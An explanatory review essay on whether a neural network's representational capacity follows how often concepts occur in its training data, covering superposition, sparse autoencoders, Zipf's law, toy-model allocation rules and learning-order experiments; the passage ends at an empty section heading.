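# Does a neural network's representational capacity follow the frequency of concepts in its training data?

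## The question and the terms needed to answer it

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next word or word fragment. What it computes depends on its parameters, billions of adjustable numbers that its developers set by training the network on an enormous collection of text, called the training data or corpus. Some concepts appear in the corpus millions of times and others only a handful of times. The network stays the same size throughout training, so everything it represents about France and Tuvalu has to share the same limited capacity. The question is whether France gets more of that capacity because people write about it more often, and how much more.

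An answer would help predict where a model has gaps, such as on small countries or languages with little text online. But the question is vague, because "capacity" has several technical meanings that can lead to different answers, and "follow" could mean a close or a loose relationship. The frequency of a concept is also harder to measure than it sounds.

### Inside the network

Software first splits the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a rare name is split into several. The network turns each token into a list of numbers and revises the list in a series of layers. The numbers at a given layer are its activations, and the length of the list is the layer's dimension, or width. Part of each layer multiplies the incoming numbers by weights, adds constants, and passes each result through a nonlinear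 function. A simple example is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A neuron is one coordinate of the nonlinear function's output. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition for transformers, the design behind most current language models. Image models can work in much the same way, with small patches of a picture in place of tokens.

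During training, the model predicts the next token in a text. The training loss is a number that is low when the model gave the actual next token a high probability and high when it did not. After each batch of text, an optimization procedure adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A concept affects the parameters only through the tokens it helps to predict. Frequency should therefore matter, because a common concept contributes to many more of these adjustments.

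A feature is a property of the input that the network represents internally, such as "mentions Rwanda". *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) treats a feature as a direction in the space of activations. With three activations, a direction is an arrow in ordinary space, and the same arithmetic applies with four thousand. If an input has one feature to strength x₁ and another to strength x₂, the activations are x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, where W₁ and W₂ are the directions of the two features. A feature has its own neuron if its direction lies along a single coordinate, which seems to be rare in large language models.

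A space has room for only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. A network can represent more features than that by letting their directions overlap, which is called superposition. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the subject, works through the smallest case, in which two features share a single number. Suppose the features are "mentions quince" and "mentions cricket". The network adds 1 for quince and subtracts 1 for cricket, and a ReLU readout takes a positive value to mean quince and a negative value to mean cricket. The readout is wrong only when both are present, because the sum is then 0, the same as when neither is present. If each feature appears independently in 1% of inputs, this happens once in 10,000 inputs. If each appears in half of them, it happens a quarter of the time. Overlap therefore causes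 more errors when the features are common.

Frequency is also only one part of a feature's importance, which is how much representing the feature lowers the training loss. Dravid and colleagues list predictiveness and task relevance as other factors. Suppose one feature occurs 10,000 times and lowers the loss by 0.1 each time, for a total of 1,000, while another occurs 1,000 times and lowers it by 2 each time, for a total of 2,000. The second feature is twice as important even though it is ten times rarer. In the small networks that Elhage and colleagues trained, a feature could have its own dimension, share one with other features, or not be represented at all, and importance helped determine which.

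Features seldom line up with neurons, so researchers need a way to find their directions. The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to rebuild the activations of the first. Its encoder turns the activations into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, and its decoder adds up a learned direction for each number that is not zero. Training penalizes both the error in the rebuilt activations and the total activity in the list, so the SAE has to rebuild each token's activations from a few directions in a large dictionary. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al., 2024) trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, an Anthropic model. The largest had about 34 million directions, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. About 65% of its directions were never active in a sample of ten million tokens; the rest, about 12 million, are its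 alive features.

### How uneven the counts are

Word counts in natural language follow a pattern called Zipf's law, after the linguist George Kingsley Zipf. The second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common, the third about a third as often, and the word at rank n about 1/n as often. If the most common word in a corpus occurs 1,200,000 times, the law gives 1,200 occurrences for the thousandth and 12 for the hundred-thousandth. The long tail is the large number of items that each occur rarely.

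Zipf's law is only approximate. Moreno-Sánchez, Font-Clos and Corral (2016), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Zipf’s Law in English Texts*, tested three versions of it on more than 30,000 books, and the best version fitted a little over 40% of them. Among very rare words, counts fall faster than the inverse square of the rank, according to *Zipf’s, Heaps’ and Taylor’s Laws*. Frequency may also fall faster for concepts than for words. For 65,026 scholarly concepts, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, estimated that frequency is inversely proportional to the rank raised to the power 1.23, compared with a power of 1 in plain Zipf. In the corpus just described, a power of 1.23 would leave the item at rank 1,000 with about 245 occurrences instead of 1,200, and the item at rank 100,000 with less than one.

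This steepness makes the question important. If a vocabulary of 100,000 words followed plain Zipf exactly, the ten most common words would account for about 24% of all occurrences and the rarest 90,000 for about 19%. A network that divided its capacity in the same proportions would give more to those ten words than to the rarest 90,000 combined.

### Three versions of the claim

"Capacity tracks frequency" can mean that capacity is proportional to frequency, so that a concept mentioned ten times as often gets ten times the capacity. It can also mean only that capacity rises with frequency, by some unspecified amount, or that the network represents only concepts above a threshold frequency. The table uses invented numbers to show how a fixed amount of capacity would be divided among five fruits in each case.

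| Concept | Count in the training data | Proportional | Rising only | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| apple | 1,000,000 | 90% | 30% | 33.3% |
| mango | 100,000 | 9% | 25% | 33.3% |
| quince | 10,000 | 0.9% | 20% | 33.3% |
| medlar | 1,000 | 0.09% | 15% | 0% |
| jabuticaba | 100 | 0.009% | 10% | 0% |

If capacity is proportional to frequency, it also rises with frequency, so evidence for proportionality supports the weaker claim too. The reverse does not hold, because many allocations rise without being close to proportional. In the "rising only" column, for example, a ten-thousandfold difference in counts corresponds to a threefold difference in capacity. The threshold version instead predicts that extra mentions add no capacity once a concept has passed the threshold.

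To tell the three apart, a researcher has to measure how much capacity each concept has. Apple appears ten times as often as mango. If it also has ten times the capacity, the result favors proportionality. A capacity ratio of 1.2 favors a gentle rise, and equal capacities for apple and mango, combined with a sudden drop between quince and medlar, favor a threshold. With many concepts, a researcher can fit a curve of the form capacity = c × frequencyᵏ. Proportionality requires k to be 1, a value between 0 and 1 means that capacity rises more slowly than frequency, and no value of k produces a threshold.

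A yes-or-no test cannot settle the matter, because a cutoff in its results may come from the network or from the test. Suppose a test registers a concept only if it holds more than 18% of the budget. In the "rising only" column, it would pass apple, mango and quince and fail the other two, which is the pattern a threshold in the network would produce. A test with a 0.5% cutoff would give the same result for the proportional column. A good deal of the published evidence comes from yes-or-no tests. Templeton and colleagues, for example, recorded whether or not a dictionary contained a direction for a given concept.

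Thresholds are also soft in practice. Smith and colleagues asked 38 language models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. Recall rose along an S-shaped curve with a combination of model size and the logarithm of the amount of literature on each topic. They suggest that a model recalls a concept when its signal, which grows with frequency, exceeds the interference from other concepts, which shrinks as the model gets bigger. They say this explanation fits the data but do not claim that the data rule out others. A natural threshold frequency on such a curve is the frequency above which a concept is more likely than not to pass the test. This threshold is likely to differ between models and between tests.

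In theory, a network could have a hard frequency cutoff below which it doesn't represent concepts, or it could have no cutoff. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) describes both cases in a simplified network. Under weak superposition, the network represented the most frequent features cleanly and ignored the rest. Under strong superposition, it represented every feature, with overlap between them. The four families of open language models examined in the paper resembled the strong case. If that holds for concepts in general, a rare concept that fails a test may well be present in the network but hard to read because of interference from other concepts.

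### What "capacity" can mean

The other loose word is "capacity" itself. Researchers have looked for an effect of frequency on several quantities:

- the share of a dimension that a feature has to itself once overlap with other features is counted, a number from 0 to 1 (its feature capacity);
- the neurons that respond to a concept;
- the directions that an SAE finds for it;
- the facts about it that a model has stored, and whether a simple linear rule can read them out;
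- the vocabulary entries that a tokenizer, the software that splits the text, gives to a word or a language.

The linear rule in this list is usually a linear relational embedding, which uses one linear map plus a constant to turn the model's internal representation of a subject, such as France, into that of an object, such as Paris. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, fitted one such map to each relation, so the same map must work for every country and its capital. The method therefore tests both whether the model stores a set of facts and the form in which it stores them.

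These quantities can disagree about the same concept. Suppose a layer has two neurons, with the arrow for "quince" along one and the arrow for "cricket" along the other. If both arrows are rotated by 45 degrees, each neuron responds to both features, and quince no longer has a neuron of its own. But the arrows are still perpendicular, so each feature still has a full dimension to itself, and rotating back recovers everything. Quince would therefore score zero on a count of dedicated neurons but one on feature capacity. Shi and colleagues use this construction to show that a neuron can look mixed without any superposition.

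Similarly, in Claude 3 Sonnet, a working model, Templeton and colleagues found that 82% of a random sample of SAE features had no neuron in the preceding layers whose activity correlated with the feature's at more than 0.3. A model can also represent a concept that has no SAE direction of its own. In their example, two broader features, "large non-capital city" and "in New York state", would together be enough to specify New York City. The model could likewise name every London borough, although the largest dictionary had directions for only about 60% of them.

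How well a network appears to represent a feature also depends on the readout. When quince and cricket share one number, the ReLU readout recovers both features almost perfectly if they are rare, while the best possible linear readout recovers only half the variance of each, however rare they are. Anyone testing with a linear probe would conclude that the network represents both concepts poorly.

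Shi and colleagues tabulate seven quantities called capacity, each of which limits something different. They include limits on how far vectors can avoid overlapping, the number of distinct messages a layer can hold at a given precision, and the range of functions it can compute. Shi and colleagues also grade claims about features. Showing that a feature can be read from the activations ranks low on their scale, well below showing that the network uses it. So a finding that frequent concepts get more SAE directions does not establish that they get more neurons, and neither finding would show how well the model answers questions about those concepts.

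### Frequency, the web and wealth

Concept frequency means how often a concept occurs in the training data, as a count or as a share of tokens, documents or images. Researchers often use two proxies that are easier to obtain: prevalence on the web and economic salience, which is the wealth or market weight of the thing named, such as a country's GDP or a company's value. Neither affects the network's parameters except through the training data.

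Developers process web text so heavily before training that a concept common on the web can be rare in the training data, and vice versa. *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open language model, describes this processing in unusual detail. The model's developers started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Filtering, which included discarding documents in which a classifier found no English, removed 84.6% of the pool. Removing duplicates then cut the remaining documents by three-quarters. The developers then raised the share of science and software pages well above its natural level and repeated the pages they rated best up to seven times.

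Filters also remove more pages on some subjects than on others. In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) ran widely used filters over pages from 10.3 million websites. One set of rules removed 19% of the pages from legal sites and 47% of those from a cluster of fashion sites. If two concepts had 100 web mentions each, one on legal pages and the other on fashion pages, an average of 81 and 53 mentions would remain after that filter. The gaps between regions were smaller. The same rules removed 26% of pages from sites associated with Northern Europe and 31% from sites associated with Eastern Asia.

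The share of English in a model's training data can be higher or lower than its share of the web. English accounts for 42.1% of Common Crawl pages but 18.5% of the world's speakers, while Arabic accounts for 0.7% of pages and 4.1% of speakers, according to *How Hyper-Datafication Impacts the Sustainability Costs in Frontier AI* (2026). Widely used open models appear to be trained on an even larger share of English than the web contains. *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026) estimates the mix by having each model generate 100,000 sequences and identifying their languages. This method is indirect but needs no access to the corpus. Developers of multilingual models often give languages with less text a larger share of training than their share of the available data. In *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts* (2026), the chance of drawing text in a language is proportional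 to the amount available raised to the power 0.3, so a language with 1,000 times as much text as another gets about eight times as much training.

Economic salience is an even less direct measure of how often a concept appears in the training data. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) reports that in DataComp1B, a large collection of captioned images, the number of captions naming a country correlates at 0.81 with its GDP and at only 0.32 with its population. In a second collection, the correlation with GDP is 0.84. GDP is therefore a reasonable basis for estimating caption counts when the captions are unavailable, but the two can diverge. A war can put a poor country in the news for years without enlarging its economy, and a filter that drops pages from a rich country can lower its caption count without changing its GDP. A model may also do better on rich countries because the data mention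 them more often or because what people write about them is more varied and detailed, and GDP cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Counting how often a concept appears takes some care, even with access to the corpus. Merullo and colleagues searched about two trillion tokens for some 10,000 terms. They counted a subject and object as occurring together only when both fell within the same training sequence, because counting over whole documents would include pairs that the model never processes together. Templeton and colleagues searched for names with a space on either side, so their count for the element lead includes uses of the verb. Searching for names can also undercount a concept, because some of the country features they found also respond to passages that describe a country without naming it. When a model's training data are secret, people outside the company cannot count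 occurrences in it, so Smith and colleagues used the number of scholarly works on each topic instead. They point out that this number also reflects how many different facts there are to know about a topic, not just how often each fact is repeated.

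## How a network with too few dimensions should divide them among features

How much capacity a network should give each concept depends on how much representing a feature reduces the loss and how much error the network adds by letting two features overlap. Even perfect counts of the concepts in the training data would therefore not be enough to determine it. Researchers can work it out in very small networks trained on artificial data, because they define the features themselves and know how often each one occurs.

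### A dimension of its own, a shared one, or none

Elhage and colleagues trained networks to squeeze a list of n numbers through a layer of D dimensions, with D smaller than n, and then rebuild the list. Each number is one feature. It is zero with probability S, called the sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, so the feature occurs in a fraction 1 − S of inputs. If x is the list and W is the matrix whose columns are the feature directions w₁ to wₙ, the layer's activations are Wx and the rebuilt list is

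x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Multiplying by Wᵀ measures how far the activations point along each feature's direction. The list b holds one adjustable constant per feature, and a negative constant lets the ReLU remove small amounts of interference. The training loss is the average over inputs of

L = Σᵢ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

The factor Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature i counts. Elhage and colleagues call it importance, but importance as defined earlier includes frequency and Iᵢ does not, so "weight" is a better name for it here.

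After training, a direction of almost zero length meant that the network did not represent that feature. Without the ReLU, a network did best by giving each of the D most important features its own dimension and dropping the rest. With the ReLU, the outcome depended on sparsity. In one demonstration, a network had two dimensions for five features of different importance. When features were dense, it kept only the two most important. At 80% sparsity it kept four, arranged in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

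It is possible to work out the smallest case by hand. Suppose two features, with frequencies p₁ and p₂, compete for one dimension, and the constants in b are zero. If the network drops the second feature, the loss is I₂p₂/3, because the mean square of a random number between 0 and 1 is 1/3. If it stores the two in opposite directions, like quince and cricket, it makes no error unless both occur, and then each rebuilt value is too low by the smaller of the two. The mean square of that smaller value is 1/6, so the loss is p₁p₂(I₁ + I₂)/6. Sharing therefore beats dropping the second feature when

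p₁(I₁ + I₂) < 2I₂

The frequency of the second feature cancels out because a rarer feature saves less loss but also interferes less often, in exactly the same proportion. The comparison depends instead on how often the first feature occurs. If the second feature has a tenth of the first one's weight, sharing is better as long as the first occurs in fewer than about 18% of inputs. Elhage and colleagues compared all the options this way, including dropping the first feature instead. In both their theory and the networks they trained, the best option changed abruptly as weight and sparsity varied.

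A feature's own frequency starts to matter when representing it disturbs the arrangement of the others. In another experiment, five features of equal weight, each present in 5% of inputs, shared two dimensions as a regular pentagon. Elhage and colleagues then varied the frequency of one feature, and the others moved farther from it when it was more frequent and closer when it was rarer. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest, the best arrangement left it out, and the remaining four formed two opposite pairs.

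Unlike features in opposite pairs, features at neighboring corners of a pentagon overlap positively, and the ReLU can only partly correct this. Keeping the fifth feature therefore adds a little loss whenever any of the other four occurs, but reduces loss only when the fifth occurs.

This is the paper's most direct evidence on frequency, since most of its experiments used the same sparsity for all features. The toy model in *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics* (2026) uses separate power laws for how often each feature occurs and how strongly it affects the target.

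### Measuring a feature's share

The pentagon experiment needs a number for "room". Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of feature i as

Cᵢ = (wᵢ·wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

The dot product wᵢ·wⱼ is zero for perpendicular directions and grows as they align. The sum in the denominator runs over all features, including i itself. If no other feature overlaps with feature i, the numerator and denominator are equal and Cᵢ is 1. Each overlap adds to the denominator and lowers Cᵢ. If the network ignores feature i, Cᵢ counts as 0.

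Two features in opposite directions have a capacity of 1/2 each. Three unit arrows in a plane, 120 degrees apart, have 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = 2/3 each, and five pointing to the corners of a regular pentagon have 2/5 each. In all three cases the capacities add up to the number of dimensions. Wasteful arrangements have a lower total. For example, two arrows in a plane at 45 degrees to each other have 2/3 each, which adds up to 4/3 out of a possible 2.

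No arrangement can exceed D. To see this, let F be the D × D matrix Σⱼ wⱼwⱼᵀ, so that the denominator of Cᵢ is wᵢᵀFwᵢ. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

(wᵢ·wᵢ)² ≤ (wᵢᵀFwᵢ)(wᵢᵀF⁻¹wᵢ)

and therefore Cᵢ ≤ wᵢᵀF⁻¹wᵢ. Added up over all features, the right-hand side equals the trace of F⁻¹F, which is D. (If the directions do not span all D dimensions, the same argument gives a lower limit.) Capacity is thus a budget, and a feature can gain some only at the expense of others once the network has spent it all. Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, report that trained toy networks do end up close to the limit.

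### The allocation rule

Scherlis and colleagues ask which division of this budget gives the lowest loss. Suppose two features each have part of a dimension. If a little more capacity would lower the loss more for one feature than for the other, shifting capacity to that feature would reduce the total loss. So at the best allocation, the marginal value of capacity is the same for every partly represented feature. A feature with a full dimension may have a higher marginal value, since it cannot take any more capacity, and an ignored feature may have a lower one.

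This condition doesn't depend on the details of the network, as long as extra capacity never hurts and the network can divide its capacity in any way. If capacity has diminishing returns, the network does best to spread it over several features, which then share dimensions. If the returns are increasing, each feature should get either a whole dimension or no capacity at all.

To get actual numbers, Scherlis and colleagues solve a network that squares its inputs instead of applying a ReLU. The features xᵢ are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1, and the network has to compute Σᵢ vᵢxᵢ². The coefficient vᵢ is what they call the importance of feature i. The network has D neurons, each of which squares a weighted sum of the features, and it adds up the results and a constant. Its expected squared error is

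(k − 1) Σᵢ (qᵢ − vᵢ)² + 2 Σᵢ qᵢ²(1/Cᵢ − 1)

where qᵢ = wᵢ·wᵢ is the squared length of the feature's direction. The first sum is the error in the network's response to each feature, and the second is interference. The number k is the kurtosis, the average of xᵢ⁴ (and has nothing to do with the exponent k used earlier for fitting curves). It is 3 for a bell curve and much higher for a feature that is usually absent. For a feature present in a fraction p of inputs, with values spread evenly around zero when present, k is 1.8/p.

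The allocation follows in three steps:

1. Differentiating the loss shows that the marginal value of capacity for feature i is 2(qᵢ/Cᵢ)², which involves no other feature.
2. For a given capacity, the best squared length is qᵢ = (k − 1)vᵢ / (k − 3 + 2/Cᵢ).
3. Equal marginal values mean that qᵢ/Cᵢ is the same number, λ, for every partly represented feature. Putting qᵢ = λCᵢ into the second step and solving for Cᵢ gives the rule.

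Cᵢ = ((k − 1)/(k − 3)) (vᵢ/λ) − 2/(k − 3)

Results below 0 count as 0, and results above 1 count as 1. The value of λ is set so that the capacities add up to D. A feature gets a full dimension if vᵢ is greater than λ and nothing if vᵢ is less than 2λ/(k − 1). The formula applies only when k is greater than 3. Otherwise, the D most important features get one dimension each and the rest get nothing.

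With D = 2, k = 23 and five features with importances 8, 4, 2, 1 and 0.5, the rule becomes Cᵢ = 1.1vᵢ/λ − 0.1. If the top feature is capped at 1 and the bottom one gets 0, the middle three share the remaining dimension, so 1.1 × 7/λ − 0.3 = 1, which gives λ ≈ 5.92. The middle three features' capacities are then about 0.64, 0.27 and 0.09.

The marginal values confirm the guess that the top feature gets a full dimension and the bottom one gets none. The marginal value is 2λ², or about 70, for the three partly represented features. It is still 128 for the top feature at full capacity, and only 60.5 for the bottom one at zero capacity. The next table adds a lower and a higher kurtosis for comparison.

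| Importance | Capacity at k = 5 | Capacity at k = 23 | Capacity at k = 203 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.06 |

Allocation is therefore capped at the top, linear in the middle and zero at the bottom. The linear range is not proportional to importance. At k = 23, doubling importance from 1 to 2 triples the capacity, because the rule subtracts 0.1 in both cases. As k rises, the subtracted amount shrinks and capacity in the middle range becomes nearly proportional to importance. If values are evenly spread, k = 5 corresponds to features present in 36% of inputs, k = 23 to 8% and k = 203 to just under 1%. A concept present in one of every 10,000 inputs would have k = 18,000, making the subtraction negligible.

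The exact shape is specific to the squaring network. When Scherlis and colleagues trained versions with a ReLU or a similar function, they got the same general pattern, with sharp jumps for common features and gradual sharing for sparse ones. In the networks of Elhage and colleagues, capacities changed less smoothly and stayed at 1/2 over a wide range of weights. With six features in three dimensions, a feature sometimes kept sharing dimensions even when its weight was orders of magnitude greater than any other's.

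### From importance to frequency

The worked example does not specify how often each feature occurs. All five features have the same k, so they occur equally often if their values have the same spread. The feature with importance 8 matters more to the target than the feature with importance 0.5, but is then no more common.

Reading vᵢ as frequency while keeping a single k would require the odd assumption that common features vary more in strength than rare ones, by just enough to offset the effect of frequency on kurtosis. Giving each feature its own k is more natural. Scherlis and colleagues do not treat this case, but their derivation still works, because the terms for one feature do not depend on the kurtosis of another.

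Suppose that features are independent, that they have the same evenly spread strengths when present, and that they all have the same effect u on the target at a given strength. Rescaling each feature to variance 1, as the model requires, makes vᵢ equal to u × pᵢ and kᵢ equal to 1.8/pᵢ. For rare features the rule then reduces to approximately

Cᵢ ≈ pᵢ(u/λ − 1.1)

so capacity is proportional to frequency, up to the cap. (Because of the rescaling, Cᵢ counts each overlap by the interference it causes on average, not by how bad it is when the other feature occurs.) There is no frequency cutoff at the bottom. If features differ in u, a rare feature gets nothing when its u is below about 1.1λ, whatever its frequency. This is the cancellation from the two-feature case again: how often a feature occurs affects how much capacity it gets, and how much it helps each time determines whether it gets any.

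The cap makes a large difference when frequencies are as uneven as in language. If the frequencies of 100,000 words follow Zipf's law exactly, the layer has 1,000 dimensions, and every word again has the same u, then the 130 or so most common words get a dimension each. Each less common word gets a capacity of about 131 divided by its rank, which is 0.13 at rank 1,000 and 0.0013 at rank 100,000. The ten most common words account for 24% of occurrences but get 1% of the capacity, while the rarest 90,000 account for 19% of occurrences and get 30% of the capacity.

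So even under assumptions that favor proportionality, the most frequent features get far less than a proportional share of the dimensions. The least realistic of these assumptions is that u is equal for all features. We have no reason to expect an occurrence of a very common word like "the" to be worth as much to a model as an occurrence of "Tuvalu".

### Omission or overlap

The toy networks of Liu and colleagues come closer to the statistics of language. The networks used the ReLU design, with 1,000 features in some experiments and 10,240 in others, and every feature had the same weight. In the main series, a feature's frequency was proportional to its rank raised to the power −α, with α between 0 and 2.

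The experiments controlled superposition through weight decay, a common training setting that shrinks all weights slightly at every step. Under decay, a feature's direction persists only if it lowers the loss enough to offset the shrinking. The experiments also used negative weight decay, which pulls every feature's direction toward a length of 1. A feature counted as represented if its direction was longer than 1/2.

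With strong enough positive decay, superposition was weak, and the network represented roughly as many features as it had dimensions, mostly the most frequent ones. The loss closely matched the total frequency of the omitted features. For example, with 1,000 features, 100 dimensions and α = 1, a network that keeps only the 100 most frequent features omits the other 900, which account for about 31% of occurrences. Capacity here follows frequency as a threshold, with the network mostly representing features above a certain frequency and omitting those below it. The threshold falls as the network gets wider.

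With negative decay, superposition was strong. Frequency still mattered, but rare features overlapped more instead of disappearing. The more frequent features had directions slightly longer than 1 and stayed nearly perpendicular, with a mean squared overlap of about 1/D. Up to roughly D²/2 features fitted into this group, or about 450 in 30 dimensions. The rest had shorter directions and larger overlaps. In some networks, these overlaps were close to complete and hardly smaller in wider layers. Liu and colleagues consider the two groups a simplification and suspect that the room a feature gets shrinks continuously as it becomes rarer, which would be the "rising only" version of the claim.

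The networks with strong superposition had a lower loss than those of the same width with weak superposition, and their loss was inversely proportional to the number of dimensions when α was below about 1.5. Smith and colleagues estimated an α of 1.23 for scholarly concepts, which is within this range.

But negative weight decay partly forces the network to represent every feature, because it pushes every feature's direction toward the same length. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent phases of superposition*, instead varied the width of the same toy network. With 10,000 equally frequent features, about 50 of them active in each input, a narrow network represented some features well and ignored others, even though the features were statistically identical. Wider networks represented more features, and at a critical width the network represented all of them. This critical width grew roughly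 in proportion to the number of features active at once. Even the narrow networks represented more features than they had dimensions, so the features they represented overlapped even though they left others out.

When Guo and colleagues made the frequencies unequal, the more frequent features were more likely to get a direction in narrow networks, and they took up more space. The more steeply the frequencies fell off, the wider the network had to be to represent every feature. Frequency helps determine which features a narrow network drops, but whether there is a cutoff depends on the network's width and on how many features are active at once. A network can also represent one feature and drop an identical one, so a missing feature is not necessarily rare.

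Liu and colleagues compared their toy networks with language models from the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia families, which had roughly 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They used each model's language-model head, the final matrix, which turns the last activations into a score for every token that could come next. The matrix has one row for each token in the vocabulary, and they treated each token as a feature and its row as the feature's direction.

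No row had zero length, even though the vocabularies contain tens of thousands of tokens and the layers have at most a few thousand dimensions. The mean squared overlap between rows was roughly 1/D, with considerable scatter. The part of the loss that depends on model size scaled as width to the power −0.91 (± 0.04), compared with a predicted exponent of −1.

This is good evidence that these models do not make room for common tokens by leaving rare ones out. It does not show whether common tokens get more room, because the published lengths and overlaps are not broken down by token frequency. Tokens are also an easy case, because developers usually build a vocabulary from frequent strings, so even a rare token tends to be more common than a concept from the long tail. Shi and colleagues point out that the analysis covers only each model's head, not the intermediate layers, where one would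 look for a feature such as "mentions Rwanda".

### From toy networks to trained ones

Researchers at Redwood Research, DeepMind and OpenAI reproduced the basic toy experiments of Elhage and colleagues, whose paper includes their comments. Elhage and colleagues expected superposition to occur in real networks but were much less sure that the pentagons and other shapes would. As indirect support, they noted that in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, more neurons respond to unrelated things in later layers, where features are more specific and therefore presumably rarer.

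The allocation rule's biggest gap is probably that it assumes features occur independently, whereas concepts in text come in clusters. When Elhage and colleagues made two features always occur together, the network tended to give them perpendicular directions, or merged them into one if it had too few dimensions. Features that never occurred together tended to end up in opposite directions, where sharing a dimension causes little interference. Two equally frequent concepts could therefore get different amounts of capacity, depending on which other concepts appear alongside them.

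Overlap may even be useful. Ivanov and colleagues distinguish features that overlap only to save space from features that overlap because they are related, such as the days of the week, which a model may arrange in a circle. Cᵢ is a purely geometric quantity, as Shi and colleagues note, so it counts both kinds as lost capacity.

The rule also describes the best allocation, which training may not find. In the pentagon experiment, Elhage and colleagues had to train each network several times and keep the best result, because optimization often got stuck in a worse arrangement. Developers usually complete only one full training run for a language model. The model also has many layers, each with its own dimensions to divide among features, and it learns to predict tokens instead of rebuilding a list of features.

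Even if the rule held exactly, nobody could yet apply it to a real model, because it requires the importance and kurtosis of every feature. Elhage and colleagues list estimating importance and sparsity in real models as an open problem. The budget argument can still help researchers decide what to look for, and Dravid and colleagues build on it in their model of how features compete for neurons.

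The cap of one dimension applies to each feature, not to each concept. A model might have separate features for France as a country, as a football team and as a source of wine, and each could have up to a full dimension. Capacity for a very common concept could then keep growing with frequency after its first feature has reached the cap, as the model represents finer distinctions within the concept.

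## Frequency against simplicity, learning order and usefulness in controlled experiments

Training may not allocate a network's capacity in the best way. Common features influence more of the weight updates, so they may end up with a larger share of the activations even when the network has room for every feature. To test this, researchers build training sets in which they control how often each feature occurs, how hard it is to compute and how much it helps with the task.

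### Why common features get ahead

Consider a network with a single weight w that has to reproduce a feature's strength. The right answer is w = 1, and w = 0 means that the network ignores the feature. Each example that contains the feature pushes w toward 1 by an amount proportional to the remaining error, 1 − w. Examples without the feature contribute nothing. If the feature occurs in a fraction p of examples, the average push is proportional to p(1 − w), and a weight that starts at zero follows

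w = 1 − exp(−cpt)

where t is the number of steps and c depends on their size. Suppose one feature occurs in half of the examples and another in a tenth. By the time the common feature's weight reaches 0.99, the rare feature's weight is at about 0.60. It will get to 0.99 too, but it takes five times as long.

Adding a second layer widens the gap. The effective weight is then the product of two weights, and the gradient for each is proportional to the other. If both start near zero, the product barely changes at first, then rises steeply and levels off. If the product starts at 0.001 for both features, it is still about 0.01 for the rare feature when it reaches 0.99 for the common one.

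This is only a head start, but it can last if training ends before the rare feature catches up, or if the network already does its task well with the common features, which leaves little error to learn from. A feature learned late may also have to fit around directions that other features already use.

Mutlu (2026), in *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence*, tested whether early training has lasting effects. Pairs of small networks started from identical weights and learned to recognize handwritten digits. One network in each pair trained first on the digits 0 to 4 and then on 5 to 9, and the other did the reverse. Both then trained on the same balanced mix of all ten. In 16 of 20 pairs, the two networks' accuracies came within 0.2 percentage points of each other, with both at 97% or more. At that point their activations still differed by an average of 0.139 on a scale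 where 0 means perfect agreement. In five pairs that continued for 50,000 updates on the shared data, the difference was 0.190, so it showed no sign of shrinking. This scale does not measure which digits took up more of the activations, so the results are evidence that the effects of early learning last, but not that early features get a larger share.

### Sensitivity that comes to match the data

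In *Efficient neural codes naturally emerge through gradient descent learning*, Benjamin, Zhang and colleagues (2022) looked for an effect of frequency in image-recognition networks of three designs, all trained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. They showed each network a striped pattern, rotated it slightly and measured how much the activations in each layer changed. The activations changed most when the stripes were near horizontal or vertical, the most common orientations in photographs. Networks with random weights did not show this difference.

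When Benjamin and colleagues retrained networks on photographs tilted by 45 degrees, the networks' sensitivity to orientation shifted only part of the way to match. Some of that sensitivity came from the networks' design, which combines pixels over a square grid. Color is a cleaner test because the grid should not affect it. Sensitivity to hue followed the frequency of hues in ImageNet. When the researchers shifted every hue by 90 degrees on the color wheel and retrained a network, its sensitivity shifted correspondingly.

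A shortage of capacity is an unlikely explanation, since the internal layers had more units than the images had pixels. Benjamin and colleagues also analyzed a linear network that only had to reproduce small image patches and had as many internal dimensions as pixels. This network could reproduce the patches perfectly by treating every component of the image equally. But it learned the components one at a time, starting with those that varied most in the data, so it was more sensitive to them whenever training stopped. A match between frequency and sensitivity therefore doesn't show that a network is short of dimensions.

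Common features also tend to be more important. To separate frequency from importance, Benjamin and colleagues trained a small network to sort striped patterns into 60 bins by angle, with the most common angle three times as frequent as the rarest. They randomly deleted more labels for the common angles, until each angle carried the same total information about its label. This roughly equalized importance, but the network still became more sensitive to the common angles. When they instead made the angles equally frequent but unequally informative, the network became more sensitive to the more informative ones.

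### Simple features and common features

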